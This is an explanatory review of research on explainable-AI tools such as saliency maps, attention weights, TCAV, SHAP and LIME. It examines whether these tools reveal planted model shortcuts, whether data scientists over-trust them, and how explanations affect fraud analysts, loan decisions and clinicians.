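A known fault is easier to find because the auditor can choose what to examine. Suppose one X-ray in a hundred has the tag. An auditor who looks at maps for 20 randomly chosen X-rays has an 82% chance of seeing no tag. Even with a tagged X-ray, they must ask for a map of the pre-puberty score, because the tag doesn't raise the scores of the other groups. Then they have to notice the tag among the other bright areas and recognize it as a problem. An auditor who already suspects the tag can choose tagged X-rays and map the right score. They hardly need a map, since they can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the answers change.

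The same difficulty affects other kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept such as "has a hospital tag". The user has to think of the concept and collect example pictures of it. Scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that the model relied on the tag. The researchers also tested a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the blur.

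They then used the dog classifier in a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, and warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw no explanation gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps the median was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people more cautious but did not make them reject the model, even after a warning. Only participants who were warned and also saw TCAV scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

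Saliency maps can sometimes reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, even in pictures that don't contain it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network on cats and automobiles after adding a small white square to the top left corner of every automobile picture. On pictures without the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in that corner 92% of the time, versus 56% for a gradient-based saliency map. The network had presumably learned to check that corner, and a user might well wonder why the map highlighted it when it was empty. But this depends on the square always being in the same place, and the position of Casper and colleagues' patches varied.

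Researchers have also looked for patterns across many maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they sorted heatmaps into groups. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) takes this further for cases where nobody knows the shortcut and it may differ from picture to picture. It groups maps by where they are bright, then intervenes on those regions inside the trained model to see whether its performance changes. The intervention matters because a bright region alone is weak evidence, as the tag on the dog pictures showed.

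None of these methods can find a trigger that doesn't appear in the auditor's pictures and has no fixed place. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine tools that generate or assemble images to provoke a given wrong answer. They planted 12 faults, showed each tool's images to a different group of 100 people, and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best tools did much better than guessing, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked for faults triggered by a picture's overall texture or style. Casper and colleagues also point out that planted faults tend to be stronger than real ones, so real faults may be harder to find.

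### Chest X-rays

In medicine, researchers can compare saliency maps with expert judgment. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, describes a benchmark of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays, using several kinds of network. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. After evaluating eight methods on pneumonia and collapsed lungs, another group of researchers also urged more scrutiny of such maps in medical imaging.

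Comparing saliency maps with radiologists' annotations is useful to a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, but it gives much weaker evidence of what a network uses. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier designed to be self-explaining, makes this objection to CheXlocalize, a benchmark that scores saliency maps on how well they locate disease. Radiologists often mark an enlarged heart by outlining the whole heart, while saliency methods typically highlight only the edges that best separate it from a normal one. Both are reasonable, but the map loses points. The opposite error, in which a misleading map matches the radiologist's annotation, is more dangerous. If a network detects fractures from the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, a map that highlights the bones will look right to a radiologist but misrepresent what the network uses.

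The alternative is to score maps by their effect on the model. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* showed a network only the parts of each chest X-ray that a map ranked highest, gradually increased the share shown, and recorded the network's prediction score. It summarized each method by the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Guided IG, a version of Integrated Gradients, scored highest at 0.735, and the standard version scored 0.711. A random mask scored 0.683, higher than Grad-CAM (0.594) and two methods derived from it (both about 0.49).

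Grad-CAM agreed with people best of seven methods in one study, but did worse than chance in another that measured its effect on a network. The studies used different networks, so the results don't strictly conflict. The second measure also has problems. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* advises caution with it because the maps it ranked lowest looked more focused and did better on a related measure. Scattered random pixels may also preserve the general look of a chest better than one complete patch does, which would give the random mask an unfair advantage. A hospital that wants to know whether its network relies on the letters would learn more by covering them and running the network again.

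### Attention weights

Attention weights seem to avoid these problems because the model itself uses them to average information from different positions in the text. If the weight on "terrible" in a film review is 0.8, a reader would naturally conclude that the word decided the model's verdict.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives two reasons to doubt that attention weights show what a model uses, based on experiments with a variety of language tasks. The learned weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. Very different weights could also produce an equivalent prediction for the same text.

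A small example shows how the second result is possible. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. An attention display would show all the weight on the middle word in the first case and none in the second, though everything computed from the average would be identical. Real networks hold a long list of numbers at each position, so exact matches between averages are harder to find, but the averages can differ as long as the final prediction is the same.

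Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with the rest of its processing, so replacing them by hand for one review doesn't show that any trained model would produce the replacements. A different set of weights might also be a good explanation of a different model.

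"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first gives every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, attention contributes little on that task, so there is little to explain. The second trains the same model from several random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The third freezes a set of weights and reuses them in a simple diagnostic model to see whether they carry useful information about the words. The fourth trains an entire model to use misleading weights, instead of changing them one text at a time. This training did produce misleading weights, but they performed poorly on the third test, so the original weights seem to contain information about the task that the misleading ones lack.

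Wiegreffe and Pinter claim only that the earlier work doesn't disprove the usefulness of attention, which is fair. For an auditor, though, Jain and Wallace's first result is more serious. A large weight on a position with no relevant information may have little effect on the output. In a transformer, each position in the later layers also contains information from other positions, so a thick line to "terrible" in an attention display may reflect information from the "not" before it. The display shows the weights correctly, but not how much they changed the answer.

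Researchers still haven't settled whether attention weights show what a model uses. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, said the debate was unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. The 2026 paper notes that most earlier evidence comes from models that classify text rather than generate it. Its experiments use GPT-2, OPT and Llama models that generate text one token at a time. They shift 16% to 24% of the attention and check whether the model's behavior changes in the predicted direction. This is a better test than correlating weights with gradients, because two measures can agree and both be wrong. But the largest of these models has 3.2 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading systems.

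Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust and reliance. They considered only tasks where attention weights agree well with measures of feature importance, which removes Jain and Wallace's first objection, but still concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. They count saliency maps as "attention based explanations", so the result may not apply directly to the lines that BertViz draws between words. Their standard is also questionable, because a good explanation of a bad model should make people trust the model less.

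## Whether data scientists trust the tools too much

Over-trusting an explanation tool means believing a wrong chart or reading more into a chart than it contains. This is different from over-trusting a model, which means deploying it despite faults that should have prevented that. An accurate chart can give people good reason to distrust a model, as LIME's explanations did with the newsgroup classifier.

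In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people who were not experts in machine learning viewed biased models through charts made with SHAP, LIME and three other tools. The better they understood the charts, the less they trusted the models, largely because they noticed the bias. But the study also found that changing a chart's design could make a model seem less biased and raise trust in it, even when people still understood the chart well. People may therefore trust a model because it is fair or because the chart makes its bias harder to see.

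Most of the evidence on data scientists comes from three studies, published in 2020, 2024 and 2026. They aren't fully independent, because Harmanpreet Kaur co-wrote all three. Nori and Jenkins, who built InterpretML, also co-wrote the 2020 study, which compared InterpretML with SHAP.

### A spike at age 38

For the 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what tended to go wrong in their daily work. They built six common problems into a task and watched 11 other people attempt it. Each participant got 1994 US census data, a finished model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, a set of charts and a printed tutorial. Six used the charts from InterpretML's glassbox model, and five used SHAP on a boosted-tree model that was about equally accurate.

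| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
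| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model by looking at 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. This average makes the charts look more useful than they were, because the researchers raised the last two problems in their questions, and a person could answer the question about 1994 data without looking at a chart. For the four problems hidden in the data, the 11 participants noticed something 11 times out of a possible 44.

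The altered ages produced the most visible fault. Analysts often fill in missing values with the average, but the researchers changed ages to the average, 38, only for some of the high earners. Suppose 1,000 people in the data really are 38, and 300 of them earn over $50,000. Adding 1,000 more high earners at that age raises the share of high earners from 30% to 65%, while the shares at 37 and 39 stay the same. The model learns this pattern, so its plot for age has a sharp spike at 38.

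No real career pattern would produce a jump in income at exactly age 38, but only four participants questioned it. One remarked that 38 had the most positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Another ran a test comparing averages, concluded "All's good!" and rated their confidence 7 out of 7. That test was unlikely to reveal the fault, because filling in the average age hardly changes the average.

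Participants were generally confident, rating their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0. Their trust in the tool averaged only 3.7 before the task and 3.9 afterwards on a separate questionnaire, which normally uses a seven-point scale. People who took the charts at face value were still giving them middling trust scores, so researchers relying on the questionnaire alone would have missed the problem.

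People were much better at noticing the spike in a smaller repeat of the study at the Dutch bank ING. Baghele's (2021) master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, gave ten participants a similar task with data on applicants for home-equity credit. For a tenth of the good borrowers, Baghele changed the average number of months on file to 78, the overall average. Nine of the ten participants remarked on the resulting spike.

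The subject matter may explain much of the difference. Almost anyone can think of a reason why people in their late thirties earn well, but it's harder to invent one for 78 months on file. Baghele also suspected that easily understood features would have led to more mistakes. The less visible problems were as hard to find as before. Of ten people, one noticed the duplicate categories, two noticed the redundant features and one noticed the arbitrary bands.

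Noticing the spike didn't always lead to action. One of Baghele's participants wondered aloud why it was there, then gave the chart the highest possible ratings for being understandable and reasonable. But overall the group was reluctant to trust the model. On average, participants rated their willingness to deploy it at 2.85 out of 7, and their reasons included low accuracy and unclear explanations.

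### What people thought the numbers were

To see whether the same problems appeared in a larger group, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but participants saw ready-made results instead of exploring the data themselves. The researchers asked them to describe what each chart's axes represented.

Every chart had a score on one axis, but very few survey participants could say what it was, even though they had a tutorial on the tool. The score was a feature's contribution to the model's output or, in the overall ranking, the average size of those contributions. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings "makeshift" because the underlying methods explain individual predictions and were not designed to describe a whole model.

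| Description of the score axis | Chart for one prediction | Plot for one feature | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Even for the chart they understood best, only about 11 of the 197 gave an accurate description. This probably understates what they knew, because the question was open-ended, the survey took about 44 minutes, and someone who wrote "SHAP value" may have understood the term but not bothered to explain it. Those reasons don't account as well for the answers in the bottom row, where people often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data. Someone who makes that mistake could read a bar of 0.8 as an 80% chance of a high income, when it is only one feature's contribution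 to the log-odds.

Participants also expected too much of the tools. Some said they would use the charts to check automatically for social bias in the data or unfair outcomes, which neither tool could do. This is over-trust even if every bar in the charts is correct, because data scientists who believe the software has already checked for discrimination have less reason to look for it themselves.

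Participants who used the glassbox charts read them more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding. This supports the case for glassbox models, although the finding would be stronger evidence if researchers with no connection to InterpretML replicated it.

### Scrambled charts

About half of the survey participants saw false charts. The researchers left the model unchanged but rearranged the feature names in the overall ranking and the single-prediction charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Marital status, which came first in the real SHAP ranking, would have been beside one of the shortest bars in the scrambled one.

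The model had not changed, but people who saw scrambled charts were less confident that it was reasonable, so they did respond to what the charts contained. Yet they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than people who saw the real charts did.

Scrambling also made no significant difference to how ready people thought the model was for deployment. Across the survey, about two-thirds rated its readiness above the midpoint, despite the faults the researchers had planted in the data. That is evidence of over-trust in the model, but it doesn't prove that the charts caused it. Many participants relied on their experience and on the model's accuracy figures. One wrote that the numbers seemed good and that they "would deploy it and see if it works." Someone who decided this way would give the same rating with any chart, because they had hardly used the chart.

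Other participants made up a story to explain the charts and treated its plausibility as evidence that the model was sound. One, who saw the real SHAP charts, approved of the model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, "since they are more likely to inherit assets." Another, who saw a scrambled chart, thought the features behind a prediction of high income made "actual sense". Many different charts can fit some plausible story, so this check will catch only the most absurd faults.

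More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call both links between experience and confidence strong, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with two months of experience worried about the age spike, while another with four years saw no "red flags" in the scrambled charts.

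### Working without ready-made charts

Everyone in the 2020 study had charts, so it was unclear whether they would have done better without them. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a group without charts. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups. All participants worked on the same census data, with the altered ages and duplicated education feature, and answered five multiple-choice questions.

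Two groups saw fixed charts, one from InterpretML and the other from SHAP. Two more used interactive tools, one Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, running on the glassbox model, and the other Google's What-If Tool, which included SHAP values. Both tools let users filter the data, edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed. The control group had to write or find code for any charts it wanted. The effort column in the table gives participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

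| Group | People | Correct | Minutes | Effort | Hints used, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| InterpretML charts | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The control group answered about three of the five questions correctly, while the other groups answered just over two. The control group was also more cautious about its answers and about using the model in practice. This is closer to direct evidence of over-trust than anything in the 2020 study, because people with charts were more confident and less accurate. Across the whole sample, people who scored higher were less sure of their answers and more likely to believe the data contained errors, though both correlations were modest.

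People spent no longer with interactive tools than with fixed charts, found the work harder and were no more accurate. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues had expected the interactive tools to make people explore for longer and think more carefully. One participant described the What-If Tool as "extremely burdensome to navigate" because it had so many colors, words and switches.

### Good enough answers

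Kaur, Conrad and colleagues explain the results by satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people accept the first option that meets their own standard of "good enough" instead of looking for the best one. Someone ordering dinner through an app may pick a highly rated dish without reading the whole menu. This saves effort and often works well, but it fails when the test for "good enough" is a bad one. A clear chart may encourage satisficing by making people feel they already understand the model.

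One of the questions shows how this could happen. Participants saw a chart for one person, with the model's prediction cropped out, and had to say what the model had predicted. The correct answer was an income above $50,000, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. But the intercept, the model's starting value, had a large negative bar, so someone who looked only at the most prominent bar would answer below $50,000.

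But the design of the questions makes the results hard to interpret. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so someone guessing at random would score 40% on average. The four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. The results don't clearly show satisficing either, if that means choosing a plausible answer too quickly. Three of the five options were "plausible" by the researchers' definition (one correct and two wrong), so guessing would produce a plausible answer 60% of the time. The groups with tools chose one 55% to 65% of the time.

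The InterpretML group was probably not guessing, because it chose the plainly wrong option only 10% of the time, half as often as chance would predict. The What-If Tool group's answers were 18% accurate, 65% plausible but wrong, and 17% plainly wrong, close to the 20%, 60% and 20% expected from guessing. Many people in that group may have given up. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues similarly describe users of the interactive tools as taking shortcuts to avoid the effort. Better evidence that people settled for a good-enough answer is that those who chose a plausible wrong answer mostly picked the one that looked most obvious on the chart.

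The comparison was also less fair because the researchers wrote one wrong answer for each question to tempt people who were looking at the charts. This is a reasonable way to test whether charts can mislead, but it puts people who have the charts at a disadvantage. The gap might be smaller with questions drawn from ordinary work.

The control group also had some help. To stop people from dropping out, the researchers supplied code that ranked the features, code that calculated how predictions changed with each feature (as numbers, without a plot) and a link to a package for explaining single predictions. For the cropped-chart question, the control group could open the hint to see the chart. The experiment therefore compares ready-made charts with charts and numbers that took more effort to get, and doesn't show what happens when people have no explanations.

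That comparison is a good way to test whether ease itself is a problem. But the hints, rather than the effort, may have made the control group more accurate, since its members opened twice as many hints as people with fixed charts. Hints can't fully explain the difference, because people with interactive tools opened slightly more than the control group and still scored about 41%.

"Five times as long" could also be far off for a typical person. The control group averaged 19.7 minutes, with a standard deviation of 17.3. Since times can't be negative, a spread that wide usually means that a few people took very long, perhaps because they left the page open. A rough calculation still puts the true average between 13 and 27 minutes, well above the other groups. Some of the extra time also went into writing code rather than thinking carefully about the answer.

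The difference in accuracy is less sensitive to a few unusual people. It was 16.8 percentage points between the control and SHAP groups, though with groups of 25 the true figure could plausibly be from 8 to 26. The experiment is decent evidence that ready-made charts can lead people to worse answers on some questions, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens at work, where a data scientist may spend days on a model and colleagues may check the result.

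### Who was really taking part

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment problems that give another reason for doubt. The researchers wanted to compare novices with experts and advertised on LinkedIn and Reddit machine-learning forums. They received 400 responses with high scores on an established test of AI knowledge. When they began interviewing, they found that most of these participants knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. They discarded the whole round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts.

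An interviewer can notice such a mismatch, but it is harder to detect in an online survey. The 2024 experiment recruited from Reddit, Twitter, Discord and similar sites, paid $25, and removed only seven responses for spam-like text. The 2020 survey also recruited partly through social media, and removed 56 of 253 responses for gibberish or repeated answers. Both probably took place before people commonly used chatbots to help with answers, since the 2024 study's questions refer to 2022 as the present. But people could still have exaggerated their experience to get the gift card.

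In the 2020 survey, unqualified participants would make practitioners look worse at describing the score axis than they are. In the 2024 experiment, random assignment should have spread unqualified participants evenly among the groups, so they would lower every group's scores without creating a gap between groups. But if they dropped out of the control group more often because its task was harder, the people who remained in it would have been more serious than those in the other groups, and readers would wrongly blame the charts for the resulting gap.

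The in-person observations from 2020 and the interviews at ING don't have this weakness, because the researchers could see and question their participants. They still found that few people noticed the duplicated or badly grouped data. Together, though, the observations and interviews involved only 21 people. Since the larger samples are less trustworthy, the claim that practitioners often take charts at face value is better supported than any particular percentage.

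### Novices who relied on SHAP and did well

Naqvi and colleagues recruited again and studied 11 novices and 12 experts in video sessions that averaged just over an hour. Participants thought aloud as they used SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, then answered ten questions. The novices scored 80.9% on average and the experts 74.2%, a difference of less than one question. With so few people and such varied scores, that difference could easily be due to chance.

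Experts tended to start with a hypothesis and use SHAP to check it. They often looked closely at one chart and skimmed similar ones. Novices spent longer on the tutorial, examined every chart and returned to the charts when answering questions. They treated the charts as the truth about the model and made up explanations for what they showed. One novice suggested that passengers with expensive tickets survived more often because they were probably in safer surroundings with more boats.

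This looks like the behavior that worried the 2020 researchers, but it did no visible harm here. Many of the questions were about interpreting SHAP charts, so studying the charts closely was a good strategy. The study also had no planted fault like the age spike. The novices' scores show that they could read accurate charts, but they might still have accepted a misleading one.

The labels "novice" and "expert" are also questionable. The researchers planned to split the groups at 67% on the knowledge test, then moved people whose interviews suggested they belonged in the other group. They describe such changes as rare, but seven of the 11 novices had scored above 67%, and one expert had scored 45%. All the participants were between 21 and 30 years old, and the experts averaged less than two years' experience in their jobs. The study therefore can't show how a senior risk modeler or an experienced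 auditor would use SHAP.

### People who trusted the charts too little

Kaur and colleagues classify two of the 11 people in the 2020 observation as using the tools less than they could have. One complained that the glassbox charts were "a visualization" with no interpretation. The other became unsure how SHAP calculated its scores and wanted to go back and check every answer. That wish seems sensible for someone who has just realized that they don't understand the numbers. Most of the survey participants didn't understand them either.

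Baghele found under-use in five of the ten participants and over-reliance in three. Under-use mostly meant noticing something odd and not following it up. One participant correctly suspected that two features with similar names were the same, but still explained each one differently. This kind of under-use leaves the fault in the model, just as over-trust does.

Experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study often had a better reason to be skeptical. One couldn't tell whether a score of −0.86 was a slope (it isn't). Another said they would rather plot the passengers' ages directly than look at SHAP values for age. A simple plot may answer the question better, so this preference doesn't necessarily mean that they under-use SHAP.

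Several of these experts made a more serious mistake. When a chart looked strange because the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, they blamed SHAP and used it less. Only two recognized that the problem came from the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. The scrambled charts in the 2020 survey led people to the opposite mistake, doubting the model when the chart was at fault. A check that doesn't depend on the explanation tool can help to identify the source of the problem. In the census task, a simple count of people at each age would have shown far too many who were exactly 38.

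## Whether explanations help the people who act on them

Fraud analysts, doctors and loan officers usually can't change the model they work with or inspect its training data. They see one case, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation, and have to decide whether to follow the prediction. A good explanation would lead them to follow correct predictions more often and wrong ones less often. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly. An explanation could make this worse by making people feel that they have checked.

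### Accuracy and confidence in fraud review

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. Five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. The cases came from five datasets, including real card payments, loan applications and pregnancies. Reviewers saw the model's risk score and the raw data for each case. They usually also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, along with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

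The researchers compared eight versions of the SHAP value with a condition that had no explanation. The versions differ in how they fill in absent features. The table shows odds ratios relative to the no-explanation condition, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The brackets show 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| How the version fills in absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
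|---|---|---|
| From random real cases (marginal) | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
| From random real cases, each feature separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| With averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
| With zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
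| From altered cases with a chosen prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
| From real cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

No version clearly improved accuracy, since every interval in that column includes 1. But the intervals are wide, so the study can't rule out a benefit of several percentage points, or a loss. If reviewers got 80% of cases right without an explanation, the results would be consistent with an accuracy of 68% to 81% with marginal SHAP values, and 76% to 87% with the version in the second row.

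Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as consistent. All eight estimates are above 1, but they single out only three versions (conditional, counterfactual and the one that uses averages) as clearly inflating confidence, and marginal SHAP values, the usual default, are not among them. The study is therefore good evidence that some SHAP charts make people more confident without making them more accurate, but weak evidence that the default charts do.

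The rise in confidence is more troubling because the two charts that raised it most were also the most likely to show the wrong feature as most important. To produce the charts quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate each kind of SHAP value. The network's top feature matched the top feature from a slower, more careful calculation only 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual values, compared with at least 80% for each of the other kinds.

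Greater confidence differs from automation bias, because a reviewer can also overrule a model confidently. But reviewers' accuracy depended heavily on whether the model was right. As the error in the model's score grew, the odds of a correct decision fell steeply (an odds ratio of 0.19), while the odds of higher confidence fell much less (0.80). Some of these cases were probably hard for people too, but reviewers didn't catch most of the model's mistakes and were only slightly less confident when it made them. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) summarizes an earlier experiment that measured agreement directly. In that experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow a model's suggestion whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint performance of the people and the model.

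Developers often choose between explanation methods by computing quality scores, which need no human participants. One common score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed in order of importance. Another measures sparsity, the extent to which a few features get most of the credit, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to understand. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of the standard scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The version in the last row of the table did best on sparsity and two other scores, yet reviewers tended to rate it as confusing. The researchers didn't test whether the scores predicted accuracy, but no version clearly improved accuracy, so there was little improvement to predict.

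### Explanations written as prose

Many people find bar charts hard to read, so developers have started using language models to turn SHAP values into short narratives. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found these narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. The narratives also tended to improve users' understanding of the model considerably, but they did not affect whether users agreed with its decisions.

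Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether this kind of prose helps with practical tasks. They trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, describe its SHAP values in up to 200 words. The same language models then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgments about 60 weeks. No people took part, so the results are at best weak evidence of how people would behave, and both language models are well behind the leading ones of 2026.

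In the first task, the readers guessed which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's general accuracy figures, and 39.2% of the time when the prose was added, which is not a significant difference. But 29 of the 60 errors fell into the same range, so a reader who always picked that range would have scored 48%. Both groups scored lower than that, so the task may have been too hard for any explanation to help.

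The second task included a placebo, a description written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% without a description, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the placebo. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a description, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. That is plausible, but the differences are small, and the rise with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance.

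Their most worrying result comes from a task in which the researchers altered the record of recent electricity use. The altered figures were much too low in cold seasons and much too high in warm ones, which made the forecasts unreliable. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without prose descriptions, but only 15% with them. SHAP had correctly explained how the model used the bad data, but the fluent descriptions made the absurd figures look like normal reasons for the forecast.

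Marusich and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on 320 people, although their explanations didn't come from SHAP. GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person had a high income, and gave its reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the style became more persuasive, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four groups. Explanations did make people follow the predictions more often, both when GPT-4o was right and when it was wrong. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy can cancel out, so a study that reports only average accuracy may miss a change in how people decide.

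### Noticing that a model is at fault

Explanations could be most valuable when a model is systematically wrong and people should stop following it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested this with a model that recommended loans for 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in the test data. In the main comparison, 438 people, mostly not experts, each saw seven recommendations explained with one of six charts. Two of the applicants were identical except for their sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

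A SHAP force plot puts the scores from a waterfall chart on a single bar, and ELI5 lists them in a colored table. Ceteris-paribus plots show how the prediction would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. Anchors gives if-then rules. The scores below are totals over the seven cases.

| Chart | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
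| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Better understanding was modestly correlated with lower trust (−0.28), so understanding accounts for about 8% of the variation in trust.

Lower trust was the right response here, because the model treated men and women differently even when they had the same age, education, occupation and working hours. A lender who understood this and still trusted the model would be willing to discriminate. In a follow-up experiment that supports this reading, the researchers replaced the model with a fairer one that was nearly as accurate (79.0% against 81.4%), and trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Good charts therefore didn't just make people suspicious of every model.

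People who used ceteris-paribus plots perceived the least bias and trusted the model most, which is surprising because the plot for sex directly shows whether a man with the same details would have got the loan. Users had to work out the size of an effect from the shape of a curve. When the researchers added the numbers to the plots, understanding rose by 0.68 standard deviations and trust fell by 0.26.

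Self-interest affected trust much more than any change to the charts did. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when people thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one. This is a problem for relying on applicants to check unfair lenders, because the people the model favors have the least reason to object.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions, chest X-rays and test results. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps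 of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's prediction.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. The clinicians knew that pneumonia occurs in the lungs, so they could have seen the fault in the heatmaps.

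| Model's predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The changes are measured from a baseline of 73.0%, which the clinicians achieved without any model. Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point reduction would have left some of the harm.

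This contrasts with Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment, in which most of the students noticed the snow. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The students had to judge the classifier, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. Someone focused on a diagnosis may not stop to judge the model. However, Jabbour and colleagues used written cases, and a clinician with a real patient could order another test or ask a colleague.

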